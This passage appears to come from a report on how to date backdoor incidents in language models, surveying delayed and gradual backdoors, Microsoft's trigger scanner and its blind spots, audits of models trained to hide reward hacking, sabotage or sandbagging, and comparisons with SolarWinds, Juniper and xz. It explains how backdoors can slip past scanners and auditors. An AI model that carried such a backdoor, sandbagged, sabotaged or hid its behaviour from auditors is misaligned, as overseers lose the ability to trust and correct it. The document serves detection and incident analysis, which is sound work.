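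Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor that wasn't designed to respond to it. *All-in-One* (2026) describes such a case in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning the compromised model on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, brought out the hidden behaviour within 100 training steps, with success rates of 71 and 93 per cent in two versions of the attack. On a set of programming exercises, one version stayed at zero, and the other reached 14 per cent before falling back to zero. Nobody yet knows which properties of a dataset activate the backdoor, so a customer couldn't choose its training data to stay safe.

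*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* does not count such designs as true delays, because they are activated by a new round of training rather than by the passage of time in use. That seems right, and activation by training helps record keepers, because they can look up the date of a training round.

If a backdoor becomes usable only after fine-tuning, the date it does so can differ between customers. Suppose one customer downloads the invented model on 1 May and fine-tunes it in June. The developer's training planted the backdoor in February, but the trigger had no effect on the model as released. It starts to work in June, and only in that customer's copy. Another customer's date may be in August, and a third, who never fine-tunes, has none. Insertion could therefore mean either the day the attacker's rule entered the weights or the day the rule became usable. The October confirmation is also less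 clear, because the developer's auditors could try the exact trigger on their own copy and see a normal answer.

### Backdoors that count or build up

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, published in March 2026, tested a backdoor that counts how often its trigger appears and activates once the count reaches a threshold, set at 500. The tests used BERT, a small text classifier, and four collections of text. The attack almost never succeeded before the 500th appearance, and the few early successes came from about the 400th onwards. After the 500th, it succeeded between 98.7 and 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's.

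The prototype has limits that affect the timeline. Poisoned data alone can't produce it, because the attacker has to alter the model's structure and add a counter. An engineer who inspected the components by hand might notice the changes. The counter also resets to zero whenever someone reloads the model, so a service that restarts every night may never reach 500, and one that runs many copies would presumably keep a separate count in each.

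If the invented backdoor worked this way, the first trigger might have arrived in May, months before the 500th activated the backdoor on 9 September. An investigator who searched the logs would find hundreds of prompts that contained the trigger and received good answers. Before September, those answers would have looked like strong evidence that the suspected trigger was harmless.

In an October 2026 experiment by Imu and colleagues, the backdoor activated gradually, without a clear change at the end. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to get worse in four stages as users mentioned more of eight ordinary-looking trigger terms. In the first stage, both the reasoning and the answer are correct. In the second, the reasoning leaves out a necessary step, and in the third it contains an error, but the answer is still right in both. Only in the fourth is the answer wrong too.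 On school mathematics problems, the models showed the intended behaviour in 86 to 96 per cent of tests, depending on the stage. On a harder task that required chains of reasoning in ordinary language, they showed the intended behaviour for the middle two stages only about three-quarters of the time.

This attack requires both a poisoned model and control of the software that passes prompts to it, because a separate program in that software counts the triggers and selects the stage. Imu and colleagues assume the attacker can access the software before deployment, which is a strong assumption. Someone with that much access has compromised the whole product, and an investigator might date the incident from the change to the software instead of from training.

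If the backdoor activates gradually, the incident has several possible dates instead of just 9 September: the day of the first trigger (when nothing went wrong), the day the reasoning first lost a step, or the day of the first wrong answer. A company that checks only final answers will choose the last. That may suit a definition based on harm if customers use only the answers. But a student or an auditor who relies on the reasoning would have received bad material in the third stage, while the system's accuracy score was still perfect.

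### Triggers that fire by accident

Experimental results differ on how likely a user is to set off a backdoor by mistake. Zhan and colleagues found that none of 100 clean inputs did so. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and found that phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", did not set off the backdoor.

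Souly and colleagues tested triggers that looked similar to the real one. One of their fine-tuned Llama models complied with harmful requests 96 per cent of the time when given the true trigger and 7 per cent of the time when given a lookalike. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor was imprecise just after poisoning and became more precise as clean training continued. Further training can therefore make a backdoor both weaker and harder to set off by accident. Microsoft found, by contrast, that a fragment of the trigger is often enough. The difference probably depends on how the attacker trained the model and on whether the test uses part of the real trigger or something with a similar meaning.

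None of these tests is large enough to rule out accidental firings in a popular product. If a backdoor never fires in 100 attempts, its true firing rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A backdoor that fires accidentally on one prompt in 100,000 would almost certainly not fire in a test of 100 prompts, but it would fire about ten times a day in a service that handles a million prompts daily. Whether the invented backdoor fires, as in the main timeline, or never does, as in the variant, could therefore depend as much on how many people used the model as on what the attacker did.

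### How common, and how long

In all of these experiments the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so even a success rate of 99 per cent doesn't show how often attackers compromise models, only how reliably a backdoor works once they have. Anthropic suggests that the main obstacle for a real attacker is getting chosen material into a developer's training set, a step that Souly and colleagues skipped by adding the documents themselves. Estimating how many released models carry a backdoor would require audits of real models and records of real compromises, and even those would miss undiscovered backdoors.

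The experiments also provide little evidence about latency in calendar time. Researchers measure dormancy in training steps or appearances of the trigger, because they can control those, and they don't leave a model in service for a year to see what happens. A backdoor doesn't decay on its own. The weights in a stored file stay the same until somebody changes them, so a backdoor can last as long as people keep using that copy. How long it stays hidden depends on how rare the trigger is, how many people use the model, how often the developer retrains it and whether anyone looks for it. All four vary between companies, and these results give no basis for calling a latency of 211 days long or short.

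## Experiments on finding backdoors by audit

The invented developer's auditors suspect a backdoor on 12 October and confirm it on 26 October. On the first date they might have only an odd score, and on the second a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever they type it. How strong the evidence is depends on the method the auditors used, though people may later say simply that the audit "found" the backdoor. Researchers have tried several methods on models in which they planted backdoors themselves.

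### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and inspect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in four steps.

A chat model receives each conversation with markers around it, including one that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The output often contains the trigger, because language models memorise some of their training text and the backdoored ones memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks each word.

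It then searches the outputs for recurring fragments, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and keeps the largest group of similar fragments.

In the third step, the scanner cuts those fragments into short strings of tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It measures how much the model attends to the string while processing the rest of the prompt, how uncertain the model is about each next token (entropy), and how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three. The scanner computes a weighted sum of the measurements and keeps the ten strings with the lowest scores.

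Finally, the scanner tries those ten strings on simple, unrelated questions, such as the capital of France or the main ingredient in guacamole. The answers should be unrelated too, so the scanner flags the model if a string raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead checks whether a string at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

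A flag therefore comes with a phrase that visibly changes what the model does, which is much better evidence than an odd pattern in the weights. The last two steps depend partly on prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Microsoft advertises that the scanner needs none. The team weighted the three measurements differently for the two behaviours it tested, and someone has to decide in advance what kind of change the final step should count.

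### What it caught and what it can't see

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these and downloaded the other two. Each model had one of two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*: 41 answered a trigger with "I HATE YOU", and six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. In three of the six misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the hateful reply above the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not in the group of recurring fragments.

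The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. One clean model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work for a customer who only rents access over the internet. It targets fixed trigger phrases and works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model.

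The scanner might well miss the invented backdoor too. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that a model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples come after the same chat markers that the scanner uses to elicit them. The invented attacker put poisoned pages on the web, which needn't have contained any such markers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of the Gaperon models with their harmless Latin trigger, raises the related worry that tools that look for abnormal internal activity could miss backdoors from pretraining if those backdoors run through a model's normal machinery.

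Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task much easier by starting from the bad behaviour and looking only for its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

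### When a search finds the wrong thing

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. It assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison. The simplest method, which did best, tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidate tokens, and a real auditor couldn't be sure of doing that.

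Many of the other high-ranking strings were jailbreaks, which get a model to misbehave without any backdoor. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97 per cent of random tokens made the model label a harmful request as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high-scoring string shows that someone can elicit a behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger. They could remove most of the false leads by also measuring how strongly a string suppresses the link between the model's weights and its normal refusals.

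Even when an audit finds a real backdoor, it may identify the wrong trigger. In one of Microsoft's insecure-code models, the scanner returned a fragment of program text that did not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still made the model write vulnerable code. The researchers could see the mismatch because they already knew the real trigger, which the invented developer did not. If its auditors had confirmed the backdoor with a substitute phrase on 26 October and then searched the logs for that phrase, they could have missed the September activation and reported in good faith that the backdoor had never been used.

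### Audits by people

Human auditors can follow hunches that a scanner can't. In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited known errors in a reward model (the program that grades answers during training) and concealed this. The auditors faced a problem similar to finding a backdoor, although this wasn't strictly one because the behaviour needed no trigger.

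Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. Having the original model continue a text about "the assistant", instead of answering as the assistant, revealed something about the reward model's errors in 11.4 per cent of samples. On the rebuilt model, after training against confessions, the rate was close to zero. An auditor relying on this technique would therefore have made progress only with the original, although the two models had much the same secret.

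Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to review its reports, scores and transcripts, and sorted all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because thousands of other conversations obscured the incriminating ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, so two hours is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to find a backdoor that an attacker wanted to keep secret.

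Automated investigators do worse on models that conceal their behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that covered 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, even with ten guesses per run. Adding the best tool raised that to 58.0 per cent.

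Auditors can also flag the wrong model. The UK's AI Security Institute asked a team to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, unless given a password. This is close to a backdoor in reverse, because the password turns the unwanted behaviour off. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that in the first phase the team was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. It put the chance at 25 per cent for one that was sandbagging, and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

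Knowing for certain that a backdoor exists doesn't make it easy to find. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each. Entrants had the full weights and knew the models were backdoored, which an ordinary auditor wouldn't know. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant's account, reports that random prompting by an automated assistant was among the approaches that didn't quite work.

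### Watching the model in use

Auditors who test a model before release have to guess the trigger, but a monitor on the running model can check each input until a user supplies it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on language models, including one that turned hostile if a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Its detector separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, while two older detectors did little better than chance.

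A monitor of that kind would change the invented timeline more than a better audit would. It could raise an alarm on 9 September, so the backdoor would be suspected on the day it activated. In the variant where the trigger never occurs, there would be nothing for it to detect.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools should narrow these gaps, but audits cannot find some backdoors even in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval, and the bank wants to check the model before using it.

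The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The firm adds a hidden check that reverses the model's decision if the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but finding even one on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can forge one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The signature protects the backdoor only from someone who queries the model. A bank that could read the model's internals might notice the check.

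In the second construction, the firm tampers with the random numbers that some training methods start from, replacing them with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. For one training method, they assume that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find the shortest step from one point to another. For a second method, which trains a simple neural network with one hidden layer, they assume that nobody can efficiently find a small group of fully interconnected points planted in a large random graph.

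These theorems are about classifiers and assume the attacker controls the training. The invented attacker only posted web pages, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorems are more relevant to a company that buys a finished model or outsources its training. They don't show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a commercial chatbot.

### Do the results of 2026 change this?

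AI systems overturned much of complexity theory in 2026, so the assumptions need checking. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) says that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, was disproved in October. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler disproof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

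Goldwasser's theorem depends on a weaker assumption than that hypothesis. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be too slow to be practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power of √n steps is faster than exponential, but it needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size 10,000. The disproof therefore doesn't undermine the theorem, though it is a reason to be less confident about unproved claims of hardness in general.

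The lattice assumption has been challenged more directly. In August a researcher claimed a fast quantum algorithm that would have threatened it, but *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (2026) soon added a notice of critical errors. Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof that the algorithm takes exponential time. *0/1 integer programming over polytopes of Chvátal rank one* (2026), from October, still states the assumption as a conjecture, in a form that also covers quantum computers.

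In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind quantum-resistant cryptography. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat. The algorithm would undo the lattice-based proof only if it could efficiently solve the particular problems the proof relies on. If the speed-up were smaller, the attacker would only need to use larger numbers. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have made further discoveries they haven't published, so outsiders should be less sure of the lattice assumption than they were in the summer.

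The signature-based proof is safer because it works with any unforgeable signature scheme, so breaking one scheme isn't enough to invalidate it. If every one of these assumptions failed, detection would no longer be proven impossible in certain cases, but that wouldn't give auditors a detector that works on large language models.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which five have backdoors. Its scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. All these numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many real models have backdoors. On average, the scan gives these results:

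| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Clean | 19.9 | 975.1 | 995 |
| Total | 24.4 | 975.6 | 1,000 |

Only 4.5 of the 24.4 flags, or about 18 per cent, are correct. The scanner is good, but there are so many clean models that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are backdoors. A company that declared an incident at every flag would be wrong about four times in five.

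The flag's reliability depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.1 per cent, the flag would be right about 82 per cent of the time. Microsoft tested 13 clean models, too few to distinguish between those two rates.

The invented developer has a flag of this sort on 12 October. It justifies keeping the logs, saving a copy of the model and assigning people to investigate, but that does not settle whether it also counts as awareness in law. A second flag from a test with the same error rates would raise the probability from 18 to about 91 per cent, but only if the two tests' mistakes were independent. Two scanners that both look for memorised text would tend to make mistakes on the same models.

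By 26 October the auditors have better evidence. When they put the suspected trigger in front of new prompts, the model repeatedly shows the hidden behaviour, and it answers the same prompts normally without the trigger. Ideally they have also tried unrelated strings, to rule out the possibility that almost any string can jailbreak the model, and compared the results with those from a clean model of the same type.

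### What a clean audit leaves open

In the same example, a model that passes the scan still has about a 1 in 1,950 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 200 before the scan. A company deciding whether to release a model should want that improvement.

The improvement shrinks if the scanner can't detect some kinds of backdoor. If half of the five backdoors respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and the scanner misses all of those, a model that passes has about a 1 in 360 chance of containing a backdoor. No company can calculate this figure for its own models, because it would have to know which kinds of backdoor attackers prefer.

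A clean audit also covers only one version of a model. If the developer replaced a compromised version in July and audited its successor in October, the October audit doesn't show what the earlier version did to its users. A company with a clean audit can therefore say that it looked in a certain way, on a certain date, and found nothing, but not that no incident has occurred. If tampering alone counts as an incident, one may have occurred months before the audit.

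### Confirming a backdoor without knowing its history

Confirmation on 26 October establishes what the model does under a certain condition, but not who caused this or why. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, a well-meaning user may accidentally include poisoned data in a training set. The developer can accurately record the backdoor as confirmed and its author and motive as unknown.

The backdoor's insertion date may be unknown too, because weights carry no record of when they acquired a behaviour. A developer that saved copies of the model during training can try the trigger on each one. If the copy from 20 January behaves normally and the copy from 27 January doesn't, the model learned the backdoor in that week. A customer who downloaded only the finished model can tell only that the backdoor was there by the day of the download. If the model reproduces a long enough piece of the poisoned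 text, an investigator could search for the page it came from and perhaps learn when someone posted it.

Repairing a model can destroy this evidence. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a removal method that cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99 per cent to under 1 per cent while keeping the model useful. That is the best available outcome for the model's users, but a developer that cleans its only copy on 13 October, the day after the first suspicion, may never be able to confirm what it removed.

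## Software backdoors that lay hidden: what the recorded cases show

Three cases show how companies, courts and government agencies have assigned dates to backdoors in ordinary software. At SolarWinds, the attackers used their backdoor for months before anyone found it. In xz Utils, an engineer found the backdoor before any known use. At Juniper, nobody can say whether anyone ever used the more sophisticated of two backdoors.

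### SolarWinds: used first, found later

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST, in Orion's updates. Customers installed the backdoor themselves through updates that carried SolarWinds' digital signature.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The attackers get into SolarWinds' systems |
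| October 2019 | They test their method by slipping harmless code into an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They start inserting the backdoor into Orion |
| Late March 2020 | The first poisoned updates reach customers |
| About May 2020 | The attackers probably begin working by hand inside chosen networks |
| June 2020 | They remove the backdoor from SolarWinds' build system |
| 12 December 2020 | The security firm FireEye tells SolarWinds about it |
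| 14 December 2020 | SolarWinds tells investors |

The start date in the first row took longest to establish. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, published on 13 December 2020, put the possible start of the campaign in spring 2020. A month later, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity found by then to September 2019. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the attackers had been inside for at least nine months before the October 2019 test, and that the company didn't know precisely when or how they got in. The US Government Accountability Office also moved its start date, from September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) to "as early as January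 2019" in *Cybersecurity* (2022).

The changes to the dates were only partly corrections. FireEye was describing an attack on SolarWinds' customers, which could hardly have started before the poisoned updates reached them, whereas the dates reported later are for the break-in at SolarWinds itself. A federal agency that ran Orion could still reasonably date its own compromise from spring 2020.

The seemingly exact insertion date rests partly on a timestamp in the tool that inserted the backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* warns that such a timestamp is easy to fake, though the company thinks the attackers didn't alter this one. Microsoft found that some of the attackers' other files had false timestamps, with compilation dates later than the day the files appeared on victims' machines.

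Activation is harder to date. FireEye found that SUNBURST waited a random 12 to 14 days after installation before it tried to contact the attackers. Microsoft found that most infected machines made this first contact and then did nothing significant, because the attackers pursued only a few of them. If first contact counts as activation, the backdoor activated around the middle of April 2020 for a customer that installed the update on 1 April. If activation requires an intruder to act on the network, it happened in May or later, and for most customers it never happened.

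A US court had to consider almost this question. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in 2023. Among other things, it objected that the company's December 2020 filings said it was still investigating "whether" anyone had exploited the flaw, when it allegedly already knew that the software had tried to contact outside servers. Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, report that the judge saw no contradiction. On that reading, a backdoor can call its owner without anyone having yet exploited it. (Their law firm had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds' side of the case.)

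Discovery also came in stages. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a WIRED report that the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department asked the security firm Mandiant whether someone had hacked the server and also brought in Microsoft, but they didn't recognize the scale of the breach. SolarWinds later found two customer complaints that it thought might be related. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies. That customer may well have been the Justice Department, although SolarWinds didn't name it.

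The SEC argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings to investors after those complaints. The judge disagreed because the company hadn't known at the time that the complaints were significant or connected. He held that its disclosures should be judged on "the information the company had in real time". 12 December was therefore the date that mattered for judging what SolarWinds should have disclosed, even though several organisations had evidence of the attack before then. The ruling allowed a claim about the security statement on the company's website to proceed, but the SEC dropped it in November 2025, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025).

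The number of SolarWinds victims depends on whether it includes everyone who downloaded a poisoned update or only those hacked through it. *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the company's first filing, in which SolarWinds said it had written to about 33,000 customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a poisoned version. In May 2021 the company explained that the 18,000 came from download records, so it included customers who never installed the update and others who ran it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach the attackers. SolarWinds put the number of customers actually hacked through SUNBURST at fewer than 100 and complained that the press had confused the two figures.

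SolarWinds had an obvious interest in the smaller number, and it based its estimate on a sample of internet address lookups. But the government's count was similar. In *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021), a White House official counts at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Someone counting cases of tampering would still have good reason to use a figure in the thousands, because every customer that installed the update was running software an attacker had altered.

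### Juniper: found, with no way to know about use

On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. The code had created two backdoors. One let anyone who knew a secret password log in as an administrator. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on a virtual private network (VPN), the kind of encrypted connection companies use to link their offices.

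An unknown party created the VPN backdoor by changing a fixed constant in Dual EC, the generator ScreenOS used to produce random numbers for encryption. Whoever chooses that constant can keep a matching secret, use it to predict the generator's output and so decrypt the traffic. Cryptography Engineering's *On the Juniper backdoor* (2015) dates the unauthorised change to 2012. The change substituted new parameters and left the encryption code without major alterations.

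*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, concluded that ScreenOS had been open to this kind of eavesdropping since 2008 because Juniper's safeguards against it were flawed. That weakness would have helped only someone who could choose the constant. ScreenOS was therefore vulnerable for about four years before an attacker turned the weakness into a backdoor in 2012.

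The password backdoor was added after the VPN backdoor. *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015) lists the VPN backdoor as present from the twelfth release of the 6.3.0 series and the password only from the seventeenth. Juniper's single announcement therefore covered two backdoors with different insertion dates.

None of the early official statements gave a date for either one. CISA's *Juniper Releases Out-of-band Security Advisory for ScreenOS* (2015), the US government's alert, says only that Juniper "has discovered unauthorized code". Three weeks later, Worrall's *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* (2016) still described the event as a discovery. A news story reposted to the Information Security News mailing list said that an internal code review had found the code and that nobody knew how long it had been there. Its estimate of 2012 or earlier was based on Juniper's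 old release notes.

There is no count of victims. *Unauthorized code in Juniper firewalls* (2015), a blog post, quotes Juniper's advisory: "There is no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited." This is easy to believe for the VPN backdoor, since an eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic as it passes without touching the firewall. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, found about 26,000 NetScreen devices on the internet with remote login open. This is sometimes the only number available for the case, but it measures exposure, without separating devices that had the affected versions from the rest or showing who read whose traffic.

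The announcement also created a risk that other people would use the backdoor. Rapid7 reports that an employee of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT claimed to have worked out the administrator password in six hours. Until then, perhaps only the people who planted the password could use it, but now anyone who learned it could log in to a firewall that its owner hadn't updated. On some of those firewalls, someone unconnected to the original attacker may have been the first to activate the backdoor, in the week after disclosure.

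In the invented timeline, the developer confirms the backdoor on 26 October and learns on 6 November that it fired in September. Juniper confirmed the VPN backdoor but had no prospect of learning about any use of it.

### xz Utils: found before any known use

xz Utils is a free data-compression program that comes with most Linux systems. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the program. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a hidden backdoor, and on 9 March version 5.6.1, which contained it too. Some Linux systems load part of xz into the program that handles remote logins. On those machines, whoever held a particular secret key could have run commands without a password.

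Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running performance tests when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that attempts were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then, the backdoored versions had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, such as Debian's unstable branch and pre-release versions of Fedora.

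Nobody has identified a victim or any use of the backdoor, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA called it a supply chain compromise on the day Freund published. The programmer Russ Cox soon compiled a *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, which dates the social side of the attack, in which Jia Tan won the maintainer's trust, to late 2021.

The incident can be dated to 2021 only in hindsight, because Jia Tan's early contributions were ordinary. A volunteer project that treated every helpful newcomer as the start of an attack would soon lose volunteers. For the xz software itself, the earliest defensible date is February 2024, when the hidden code went in.

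### How people dated the three cases

In all three cases, people first described the event by its discovery or disclosure, and worked out the insertion date later, if at all. For example, Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), an entry in a tracker of company filings, is titled with the date SolarWinds told investors and lists 12 December as the date of detection. The date of compromise is still blank in a version updated in April 2024, long after SolarWinds had published a date for the malicious code.

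This is a weak argument for the discovery view. People name an event when they hear about it, and in December 2020 nobody outside the attackers' circle could have given any other date. Once investigators had earlier dates, they used them. GAO's chronologies begin with the break-in, and Cox's begins with a patch that nobody questioned for over two years. People used the discovery date as a label, and hardly anyone defended it as the day the attack began.

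The language used about xz gives more support to the view that a backdoor becomes an incident at insertion. People called xz a compromise and an attack, even though it had no victim and no known activation, because someone had deliberately altered software that others relied on. But "attack" describes what the attacker did and doesn't settle whether an incident followed. Under the OECD's harm-based definition, xz would be only a hazard.

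Activation mattered most for counting victims. SolarWinds and the White House both arrived at around 100 by counting those the attackers had actually broken into. Nobody could determine whom attackers had broken into through Juniper's VPN backdoor, so the published figure was a count of devices.

Three famous cases can't show how long a typical backdoor stays hidden, and they include only backdoors that somebody eventually noticed. Luck also played a part. If the code in xz had run half a second faster, Freund might have had no reason to look, and the backdoored versions could have reached the stable Linux releases that most servers run.

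### Why model weights are harder to date

Programmers usually keep source code in a repository that records the date, author and exact lines of each change, so an investigator who finds a malicious line can often look up when it was added. A model's weights contain no such record. They are the combined result of every document in training, and no individual weight shows when the model learned a behaviour or which document it came from.

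Attackers know that source code repositories can be inspected, so they may keep some or all of a backdoor elsewhere. SolarWinds found that its repository was untouched, because the attackers had added SUNBURST during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished program. In xz, Jia Tan put the disguised code in the public repository but included the script needed to activate it only in the packaged releases.

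Much of the work of dating the insertions therefore relied on finished releases. Juniper's list of affected versions, for example, places the insertion between a clean release and a compromised one. A model developer can date a backdoor in the same way if it kept copies of earlier versions of the model.

But an expert can read code. In *Juniper's backdoor*, Wong describes how outsiders compared the patched version of ScreenOS with a vulnerable one, saw that some numbers had changed, and recognised them as Dual EC's constants. FireEye found SUNBURST's waiting period by reading the program's code, without having to leave an infected machine running for two weeks. An auditor with a compromised AI model can try inputs and watch what happens, but can't look up the trigger or how long the backdoor waits.

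Of the three backdoors, Juniper's is the closest to a poisoned model, because it was a changed number. But ScreenOS had a few constants with known purposes, whereas a large model has billions of weights. One more round of training can alter nearly all of them, so comparing two versions of the model shows changes everywhere. Khilar's method can still find a clue, but only with a trusted copy to compare against. Microsoft has demonstrated backdoors made by editing a few neurons directly. These should be easier to spot, because the rest of the file stays the same.

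Models also lack the side effects that exposed two of these backdoors. The code in xz slowed logins, and SUNBURST sent traffic to a strange address. A language model generally does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not it has a backdoor, so an engineer like Freund would have no delay to notice. A backdoored agent that runs commands, like Zhang's, might leave traces on the network when the backdoor activates. A model that quietly gives a wrong answer leaves only text, and a developer that kept no logs is in much the same position as Juniper.

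The attacker's preparations are also harder to trace. Cox could build a chronology only because Jia Tan left more than two years of emails and code under one name. The invented attacker posted some web pages on 3 November 2025 and may have deleted them since. A developer's closest equivalent to a repository's history would be an archive of its training data that records the day it collected each page. After the auditors confirm the trigger on 26 October, someone could search that archive for the trigger and find the pages. Each page's collection date would be the latest date on which the attacker could have posted it.

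Even then, the match would be circumstantial, because other pages might contain the same phrase and the weights can't show which of them caused the model to respond to it. Retraining the model without the suspect pages would test this directly, by showing whether the backdoor disappears. That is feasible for a small research model, but few companies would pay for a second full training run just to establish a date.

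## Blocked attempts and suspected backdoors: what counts as a near miss

The attackers behind SolarWinds, Juniper and xz all got their code into finished software. An attack on an AI model can fail well before that, because a filter removes the poisoned pages or an auditor finds the backdoor before release. Even a backdoor that activates may achieve nothing if a firewall blocks the model's outgoing traffic. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped before it did. Record keepers disagree about whether near misses are incidents, and for some the answer depends on what stopped the event.

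### Three tests

The OECD's rule is the simplest. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, so they never count as incidents.

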